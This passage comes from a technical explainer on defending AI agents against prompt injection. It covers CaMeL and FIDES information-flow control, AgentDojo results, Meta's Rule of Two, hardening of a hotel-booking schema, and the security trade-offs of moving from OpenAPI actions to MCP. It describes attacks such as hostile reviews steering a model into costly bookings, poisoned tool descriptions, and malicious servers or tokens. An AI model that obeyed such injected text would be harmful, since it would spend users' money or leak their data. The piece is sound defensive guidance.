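The hostile review arrives when the program's first line runs, after the model has written the plan. The model never receives the review, so the review can't add a second booking or change the dates. If the guest had asked only to see the free rooms, the program would contain no call to `bookRoom`, so no text from the hotel could cause a booking.

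The guest might instead ask for the quietest room according to the reviews. The program's second line would then send the reviews to the model that has no tools and ask it to choose a room. A hostile review could make that model choose the suite, and the program would book it without departing from its planned steps.

CaMeL's interpreter tracks where each value came from, so a policy can block a payment when the choice of room depends on guest reviews. The same policy would also block the payment when every review was honest, so the user would have to choose the room themselves.

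CaMeL has more trouble with requests whose steps depend on something the planner hasn't read, such as "do whatever the hotel needs before we arrive." It also can't detect false data from a trusted source. If an attacker controlled the hotel's server and swapped two room IDs, a policy that treats the hotel's data as trusted would allow the booking.

### How AgentDojo tests these designs

Researchers often test these systems with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as managing email, making payments and booking travel. Some of the data that the tools return contains an attacker's instructions. The benchmark measures whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it does what the attacker wanted. Both measures matter because an agent that refused every task would resist every attack but be no help to the user.

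According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while performing comparably on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as modest and reports much better security than three simpler defenses: limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. Limiting the tools still leaves the model with any tool the task needs, and the other two defenses depend on the model to resist instructions in the text it reads.

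Two follow-ups from 2026 extend the design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies it to systems of several agents, where one agent can pass injected text to the next. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan against those rules before running it. In the hotel example, a rule might require the guest's confirmation before any payment.

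### Labeling data and hiding the untrusted parts

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system built by Microsoft researchers that doesn't require a complete plan at the start. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it.

When the system combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label. Anything that draws on untrusted text becomes untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only two of them may read a summary of both:

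{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Software checks the labels before every call. One policy permits an action with consequences, such as a booking, only if the decision and all its arguments are based on trusted data. Another permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. The model takes no part in either check, so a review that fools the model can't change the outcome.

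These rules, applied simply, would make the hotel's assistant nearly useless. `searchRooms` returns a review with every room, so the first search would make the whole conversation untrusted and block every later booking.

FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted parts of a response from the model. Labels can apply to individual fields, so the hotel could mark `roomId` and `price` as trusted and `latestReview` as untrusted. The model would receive the first two, but only the name of a variable holding the review. The conversation would remain trusted, and the guest could still book the cheapest room.

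If the guest wants a quiet room, the main model can have an isolated model read the hidden reviews and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may accept this answer for a booking even though it came from untrusted text, because it carries so little information. A choice among *k* values carries at most

log₂ *k* bits

so a yes or no carries one bit, and a list of eight options carries three. A sentence has no such small limit and can contain a new instruction.

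Even if the isolated model can only answer yes or no, a wrong answer can waste the user's money. If a hostile guest's review tricks the model into answering that a noisy suite is quiet, the assistant may book it for a user who asked for quiet. But the review can't change the dates, book a second room or make the assistant read the user's email. A price limit set by the user would also block the booking if the suite costs more than the limit.

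On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies. Without policy checks, FIDES and every other design in the comparison let practical attacks through, so hiding the text wasn't enough by itself. With the checks off, the extra machinery made FIDES 6.3% less useful than a basic agent. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. The basic agent presumably had to obey the same policies, which would block it after it read anything untrusted.

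These guarantees depend on correct labels. Someone at the hotel has to know that guests write `latestReview` and label it accordingly, and the platform has to act on that label. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a poisoned description could still steer the model. It tracks direct flows of data, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls. For example, if an assistant contacted an oncology clinic only after reading a diagnosis, the call itself would reveal something about the diagnosis.

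AgentDojo can't measure how often people would label real services correctly. Still, a perfect score is stronger evidence for FIDES than it would be for a filter, which may fail on new wording. The FIDES policy blocks the booking because of where the text came from, regardless of how it is worded.

### Rules for combining abilities

A builder who uses ChatGPT can't replace its software with CaMeL or FIDES, but can choose which abilities to combine. Willison warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. An attacker's text can make an agent with all three find private data and send it to the attacker, but removing any one of them prevents this.

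His rule concerns data theft, so it doesn't fully cover the hotel example. A reviewer who doesn't control the hotel's server receives nothing when the assistant calls `bookRoom`. If the assistant had no other way to send data out, the reviewer couldn't steal the guest's information but could still make the guest pay for a suite.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea to cover such actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

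- **A:** it processes untrusted input;
- **B:** it can use sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as human approval. The hotel's assistant has all three, because it reads reviews (A), uses the guest's account (B) and makes bookings (C). Without A, it could not read the reviews. Without B, it could not use the guest's account or personal details, so it could not book for them. Without C, the guest would have to complete the booking on the hotel's website.

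Meta's example of a travel assistant can process untrusted input and access private data, but its ability to change state or communicate externally is restricted. A person must confirm every reservation or deposit, and the assistant can't open web addresses it constructed itself. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm blindly, so in practice this design depends heavily on the approval prompt.

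Starting a new session can also limit the damage. The guest could read reviews in one chat, choose room 204, and ask for it by number in a new chat whose search returns no reviews. The hostile text would not be in the second context window. The guest would have to repeat the dates, and a misleading review could still have influenced their choice.

The rule can also permit a harmful combination. Suppose the hotel lets anyone reserve a room without an account or payment. An assistant that reads reviews and makes these reservations has A and C but arguably not B, because it uses no private data. A hostile review could lead thousands of assistants to reserve rooms that nobody wants. Meta says the rule supplements ordinary security principles, such as granting only the access a task needs, and that principle would help here.

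### What the builder can do in the schema

The schema gives a builder some of the same protection without any change to the platform. Fewer operations and narrower fields leave a fooled model with fewer harmful calls to make. This version of `bookRoom` is stricter than the original:

```yaml
/bookings:
  post:
    operationId: bookRoom
    summary: Book one room and charge the guest.
    x-openai-isConsequential: true
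    requestBody:
      required: true
      content:
        application/json:
          schema:
            type: object
            additionalProperties: false
            required: [roomType, checkIn, nights, pricePerNight]
            properties:
              roomType:
                type: string
                enum: [single, double]
              checkIn:
                type: string
                format: date
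              nights:
                type: integer
                minimum: 1
                maximum: 7
              pricePerNight:
                type: number
                description: Price the guest agreed to, in dollars.
```

The `enum` line is a fixed list of allowed values that doesn't include the suite, so even a model fooled by the hostile review can't book it through this operation. Guests who want a suite have to use the website, and guests who want room 204 can no longer ask for it. The limit on `nights` prevents a three-month booking, and `additionalProperties: false` rules out fields the schema doesn't list.

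If the hotel accepts bookings up to a year ahead, this operation allows 2 × 7 × 365 = 5,110 combinations of room type, nights and date. Many would be wrong for a particular guest, but none can contain a diagnosis or an email, so the operation is also a poor way to steal data.

The new `pricePerNight` field lets the approval prompt show a price, which it previously couldn't. The hotel should compare this figure with its current price and reject the booking if they differ. It should also enforce the other limits on its own server.

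**Separating reading from writing.** The hotel can remove `latestReview` from `searchRooms` and offer reviews through a separate operation, `getReviews`. A guest who only wants the cheapest room can then search and book without exposing the model to a stranger's text. Searching and booking also need different approval settings, which a single operation for both couldn't provide.

Once the model has called `getReviews`, the review text stays in the conversation. A builder could put reviews and bookings in separate GPTs, but this works only if the guest starts a new chat. If the guest uses @ to bring the second GPT into the same conversation, it receives the reviews too.

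**An API can also narrow its responses.** The hotel could ask guests to rate noise from 1 to 5 and return the average instead of their comments. A false rating could still mislead someone, but a number can't contain an instruction to book a room. This gives much of the benefit of FIDES's fixed-format answers, provided that the hotel's server follows its schema. An attacker who controlled the server could return text instead of a number, and the platform would have to detect the mismatch.

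**The OpenAPI definition can leave out operations the assistant doesn't need.** An assistant that only makes bookings doesn't need `cancelBooking`. The hotel could go further and replace `bookRoom` with an operation that holds a room for an hour without payment. A mistaken hold would expire without charging the guest. An attacker could still place many holds to keep rooms off the market, so the hotel would have to limit how many rooms each guest can hold.

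The hotel could add an optional `accessibility` field with values such as `step-free` and `roll-in-shower`, which would cover common requests without giving the model a place to describe a guest's medical condition. For needs that a fixed list can't anticipate, the assistant could give the guest the hotel's phone number.

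## Does moving from OpenAPI actions to MCP remove the risks?

A builder who has narrowed `bookRoom` this way will have to redo some of the work, because OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with its 2026 plugins. In early December 2026, OpenAI listed the standard retirement date as December 11, and February 28, 2027 for workspaces with an approved deferral or under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. An earlier OpenAI notice gave the later date as February 11, so builders should follow the notice for their own account. OpenAI said that personal accounts could already no longer create GPTs.

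Custom actions don't transfer to a plugin automatically, so the builder must set up and test a replacement. For the builder's own service, that means running a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The move fixes several weaknesses of actions, especially in sign-in and in how changes reach users. It protects much less against hostile text, and it shifts some checks from the platform to whoever runs the server.

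### How MCP works

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, which correspond to an action's operations. The assistant connects to it through software called a client, which in ChatGPT's case OpenAI runs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the version published on July 28, sets out the exchange. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. The original `bookRoom` might look like this:

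```json
{
  "name": "bookRoom",
  "description": "Book one room and charge the guest.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "roomId": { "type": "string" },
      "checkIn": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
      "nights": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["roomId", "checkIn", "nights"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false }
}
```

When the model chooses the tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request. Its main part contains only the tool's name and arguments:

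```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "bookRoom",
    "arguments": { "roomId": "204", "checkIn": "2027-03-12", "nights": 2 }
  }
}
```

The server then runs its own code, which in this example sends a POST request to the hotel's API, and returns the result. The client adds the result to the context window, as ChatGPT does with an action's response.

| Part of an OpenAPI action | MCP counterpart | What changes |
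|---|---|---|
| Server address | Address of the MCP server | The address of the hotel's API moves into the MCP server's code |
| HTTP method and path | None | The MCP server's code sets them |
| `operationId` | Tool name | Tools on different servers can have the same name |
| Descriptions | Tool and parameter descriptions | Very little |
| `parameters` and `requestBody` | `inputSchema` | Very little |
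| `responses` | `outputSchema`, which is optional | Clients should check structured results against it |
| No authentication, API key or OAuth | No authentication, OAuth or a mixture | ChatGPT can't send a custom API key |
| `x-openai-isConsequential` | `readOnlyHint` and other annotations | The label describes the tool instead of setting the approval rule |
| Schema that the builder pastes or imports | `tools/list` | The server can change its list at any time |

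### Who builds the request

With an action, ChatGPT took the hotel's address from the schema and sent the request there itself. With MCP, ChatGPT contacts the MCP server, whose code builds the request to the hotel. A builder can no longer put an internal address in an OpenAPI schema and have OpenAI's servers call it.

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is still possible elsewhere. A client finds a server's sign-in page by fetching several addresses that the server supplies. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a malicious server could supply addresses inside the client's network. The sign-in service can have a similar problem, because a newer way of registering assistants requires it to fetch a document from an address that an unknown client provides. The MCP server can also build a bad request, as FastMCP did when it left arguments unencoded.

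The guidance recommends the same network defenses that would have protected Copilot Studio and LibreChat. It also warns developers against writing their own address checks, which often miss addresses written in unusual notations.

An MCP server can also stay off the public internet, whereas an action's service had to be reachable from it. OpenAI now offers a tunnel for private MCP servers. The customer runs a program inside its network that opens an outgoing connection to OpenAI and passes calls to the server. Outsiders can't call that server directly, but malicious instructions in a document could still lead the assistant to call it.

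MCP's extra server makes a connection harder to inspect. An administrator reading an action's schema could see the address, method and path of every request from ChatGPT. An MCP tool's definition shows none of these for the requests the server then makes, and the server could send the guest's dates to an analytics company as well as to the hotel. OpenAI's security whitepaper tells companies to treat data they send to a custom MCP server as shared externally, even if their workspace normally stores data in a particular region.

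### When the list of tools changes

MCP lets a server add, remove or rewrite tools while people are using it, and the server can notify clients of the change. The tools it lists may also depend on the caller's permissions, so the hotel could show `cancelBooking` only to guests who have granted permission to cancel.

OpenAI keeps a copy of what it approved, which prevents this flexibility from reviving a problem from 2023, when a developer could pass review with a harmless description and replace it later. In the OpenAI forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked why a new tool description wasn't appearing, and someone replied that published plugins use a reviewed snapshot. Any change to the tools' names, descriptions or schemas requires another review.

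Company workspaces have a similar control for servers they connect themselves. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT freezes the approved tools and inputs until an administrator publishes an update. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, the administrator sees changes to existing tools compared with the old version, and new tools start out disabled. If the live server no longer matches the approved version, calls can fail, and ChatGPT doesn't alert the administrator. An administrator might then accept the update just to get the tool working again.

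The snapshot covers a tool's definition but not the code behind it. The hotel's server could keep the same `searchRooms` definition and start returning reviews with every room, or start selling search data, and the comparison would not show either change.

### A token for each server

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server may accept calls from anyone. If it requires sign-in, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives rules based on OAuth. The builder of an action typed in the sign-in addresses, whereas an MCP client discovers them:

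1. The client calls the server without a token.
2. The server refuses and points the client to a document that identifies its sign-in service.
3. The client sends the user there, stating which MCP server it wants a token for.
4. The client exchanges the resulting code for a token, using PKCE, and repeats the call.

MCP requires clients to use PKCE and to stop if the sign-in service doesn't support it. The client must also name the MCP server in both the sign-in request and the token request, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other server.

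For actions, OpenAI's domain rule prevented a dishonest builder from combining the hotel's real sign-in page with a fake service. MCP relies on the server's name in the token for this protection. If a dishonest server sends a guest to the hotel's sign-in page, the resulting token should be valid only at that server, and the hotel's API should refuse it. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this protection depends on the sign-in service supporting it. If the hotel's sign-in service ignored the name, it might issue a token that the hotel's API would accept.

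The rules also ban token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received to another API. If a separate company runs the MCP server in front of the hotel's API, each connection needs its own token:

```text
ChatGPT ── token for the MCP server ──> MCP server ── token for the hotel ──> hotel's API
```

If the MCP server forwarded the first token instead, the hotel would have to accept tokens meant for another service. An attacker who stole such a token elsewhere could then try it at the hotel. The hotel's logs might also record the wrong sender, which would make an attack harder to investigate.

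The ban doesn't limit what the second credential permits. The MCP server may hold a key with broad access to the hotel's API, which would create the same problem as an action that used the builder's key. `cancelBooking` would be safe only if the MCP server took the guest's identity from the first token and checked that the guest owned the booking.

Such an intermediary can also be a confused deputy in another way. The hotel may identify the MCP server by one client ID, whichever assistant is using it. Once a guest has consented, the hotel may skip the consent page for later requests with that ID, including one from a malicious assistant. The guidance therefore requires the MCP server to get the guest's consent separately for each assistant and to require an exact match for the redirect address.

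This attack relies on assistants being able to register themselves automatically with the MCP server. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July that automatic registration was being phased out, though it still works for now. OpenAI's whitepaper, published a month earlier, recommends automatic registration.

### IDs that pass through the model

The July version also removed sessions, which had let a server link one call to the next. To keep track of a room on hold, the hotel's server now returns an ID, called a handle, which the model supplies as an argument in later calls.

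The Model Context Protocol describes a handle on a server that requires sign-in as "a name, not a capability," so the server has to check on every call who owns the handle, as the hotel had to for bookings. Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy is the opposite, because the reference itself grants permission.

A server without sign-in can't check who owns a handle. Anyone who has the handle can use it, so the server should make it long, random and short-lived. Because the handle is in the context window, the model could also copy it into a call to a different server.

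### Annotations in place of the consequential flag

An MCP tool can have annotations that describe its behavior. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, `destructiveHint` marks one that may delete or overwrite something, and `openWorldHint` marks one that interacts with outside systems.

In developer mode, ChatGPT treats a tool without `readOnlyHint` as one that makes changes, and asks for confirmation by default. This is safer than the rule for actions, which treated every unlabeled GET operation as harmless. If the hotel forgot to label a GET operation that canceled bookings, ChatGPT would now ask for confirmation before running it, which it would not have done under the rule for actions.

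False labels are still dangerous under MCP. The server's developer writes the annotations, just as the builder set the consequential flag, and could wrongly mark `bookRoom` as read-only. The protocol therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

OpenAI's documents differ on whether ChatGPT always asks for approval before a write operation. The June whitepaper says that write operations on custom servers are designed to always require confirmation. The newer help page on custom MCP servers says that ChatGPT "may ask," depending on the permissions and context, and that it may block especially risky actions. A hotel should therefore assume that some bookings will arrive without the user having been asked to confirm them. Approval fatigue also makes the confirmation requests that do appear less effective.

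### What stays the same

Replacing the OpenAPI schema with an MCP tool list doesn't change how the model processes text, so poisoned descriptions and hostile reviews can steer it as they could with actions. OpenAI tells plugin developers to assume that prompt injection and malicious inputs will reach their servers.

An MCP tool's input schema has the same limits as an OpenAPI action's schema. A free-text `request` field would let the model tell the hotel about a guest's chemotherapy over MCP as easily as through an action.

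Combining services has become easier. A custom GPT could use either actions or apps, but not both. Users can now call several apps from one message, and a custom server and a published plugin can share a conversation. Selecting an app applies only to the current message, but the app's results stay in the chat. This brings back the conditions for Rehberger's cross-plugin attack of 2023.

Two servers may also offer tools with the same name, such as `search`. The client then has to tell them apart, and it can't rely on the names the servers give themselves because those may match too. The protocol suggests that clients add a server identifier to each tool's name, but doesn't require it.

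### Servers made from an OpenAPI schema

A company that already has an OpenAPI schema has little reason to write its MCP tools by hand. The schema lists each operation's `operationId`, description and parameters, which is almost everything a tool definition needs. Amazon's gateway and FastMCP convert schemas automatically, and the underlying API keeps running as before.

The API's weaknesses carry over to MCP tools generated from its OpenAPI schema. If the hotel's API cancels any booking whose number it receives, the generated `cancelBooking` tool will do so too. If the API's search returns guest reviews, the generated search tool will also return them. The conversion may expose more than a hand-written action did, because the hotel's full schema probably includes operations for staff and for other programs. A developer should choose the operations and narrow their inputs and responses before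 generating the tools.

A converter that annotated every GET operation as read-only would bring back the old default, so someone who knows what the API does should check each annotation.

### Code on the user's computer

OpenAPI actions ran on remote servers. An MCP server can also run on the user's computer, where it may have the same file access as the assistant's software. ChatGPT connects only to remote servers, but plugins for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can include local ones. These plugins can also include hooks, scripts that run at set moments, such as before each tool call.

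A malicious local server can do harm without misleading the model, because its code is already running. The Model Context Protocol's guidance requires software that installs local servers with one click to show the complete command and get the user's approval. It also recommends restricting the server's access to files and the network. OpenAI advises companies to inspect a plugin's commands, credentials and network destinations before distributing it. That inspection takes more work than reading a schema, and few ordinary users could do it.

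### Developer mode and private servers

OpenAI calls developer mode, which gives ChatGPT full access to MCP tools, "powerful but dangerous." It warns of prompt injection, model mistakes that could destroy data, and malicious servers designed to steal information.

Users can now add a custom server from ChatGPT's newer plugins page without turning on developer mode, though they must acknowledge a risk warning for each server. The warning appears when they are deciding whether to add the server, but it gives them little information about whether that server is trustworthy.

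OpenAI doesn't vet or certify custom servers, so a company that connects a private server has to do its own review. OpenAI's whitepaper describes other protections, including blocks on known malicious domains and automated checks on tool calls. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* cautions that the company's safeguards "do not eliminate third-party or prompt-injection risk."

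### What plugin review can catch

Plugins in OpenAI's public directory go through a review. OpenAI's submission rules require developers to verify their identity, and the portal requires them to prove they control the server's domain. The portal also scans the server's tools. A stranger would find it harder to publish a fake Harbor Hotel plugin than a GPT with that name.

The rules in OpenAI's *Plugins*, its documentation for developers, cover many of the problems that researchers found in earlier products:

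| Earlier problem | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Expedia's description told ChatGPT to use it for any travel question | Descriptions must not steer the model away from other plugins or claim requests too broadly |
| Actions collected passwords and API keys | Tools must not collect credentials, payment card data, government identifiers or protected health information |
| AdIntelli received keywords from conversations to choose advertisements | Plugins must not serve advertisements |
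| Builders connected GPTs to other companies' APIs | Plugins must not be mainly unofficial connectors to another company's service |
| Builders could mark a payment as inconsequential | Developers must justify each annotation, and wrong labels can lead to rejection |

A reviewer can check most of these rules by reading the tool definitions and trying the plugin. A rule alone is weaker evidence of compliance than such a check, since some GPTs collected credentials despite OpenAI's earlier ban.

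OpenAI also tells developers to avoid fields for a city or coordinates and to get the user's location from ChatGPT instead. This would keep a clinic's street address out of a weather request, but it doesn't suit someone who wants the forecast for a city they plan to visit.

Some flaws are very hard for a reviewer to detect. OpenAI requires the developer of a plugin with sign-in to supply a demo account, so a dishonest developer can program the server to recognize that account and hide any abuse. Testing whether one guest can cancel another's booking requires two accounts, so a single demo account isn't enough. The reviewer also can't see what the server does with the data it receives, or predict what a stranger will later write in a hotel review. OpenAI can disable a plugin once it discovers abuse, but by then some users may have lost data or money.

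The rule that would help most against the hostile review requires plugins, except those from a few partners in a trial, to send users to the developer's own website to complete a purchase. The rules currently allow sales only of physical goods, so it is unclear whether a hotel could sell rooms at all. If it could, the model might still pick the suite, but the guest would see the price on the hotel's own page before paying. A private server isn't checked against these rules, so its `bookRoom` tool could still charge the guest from the chat.
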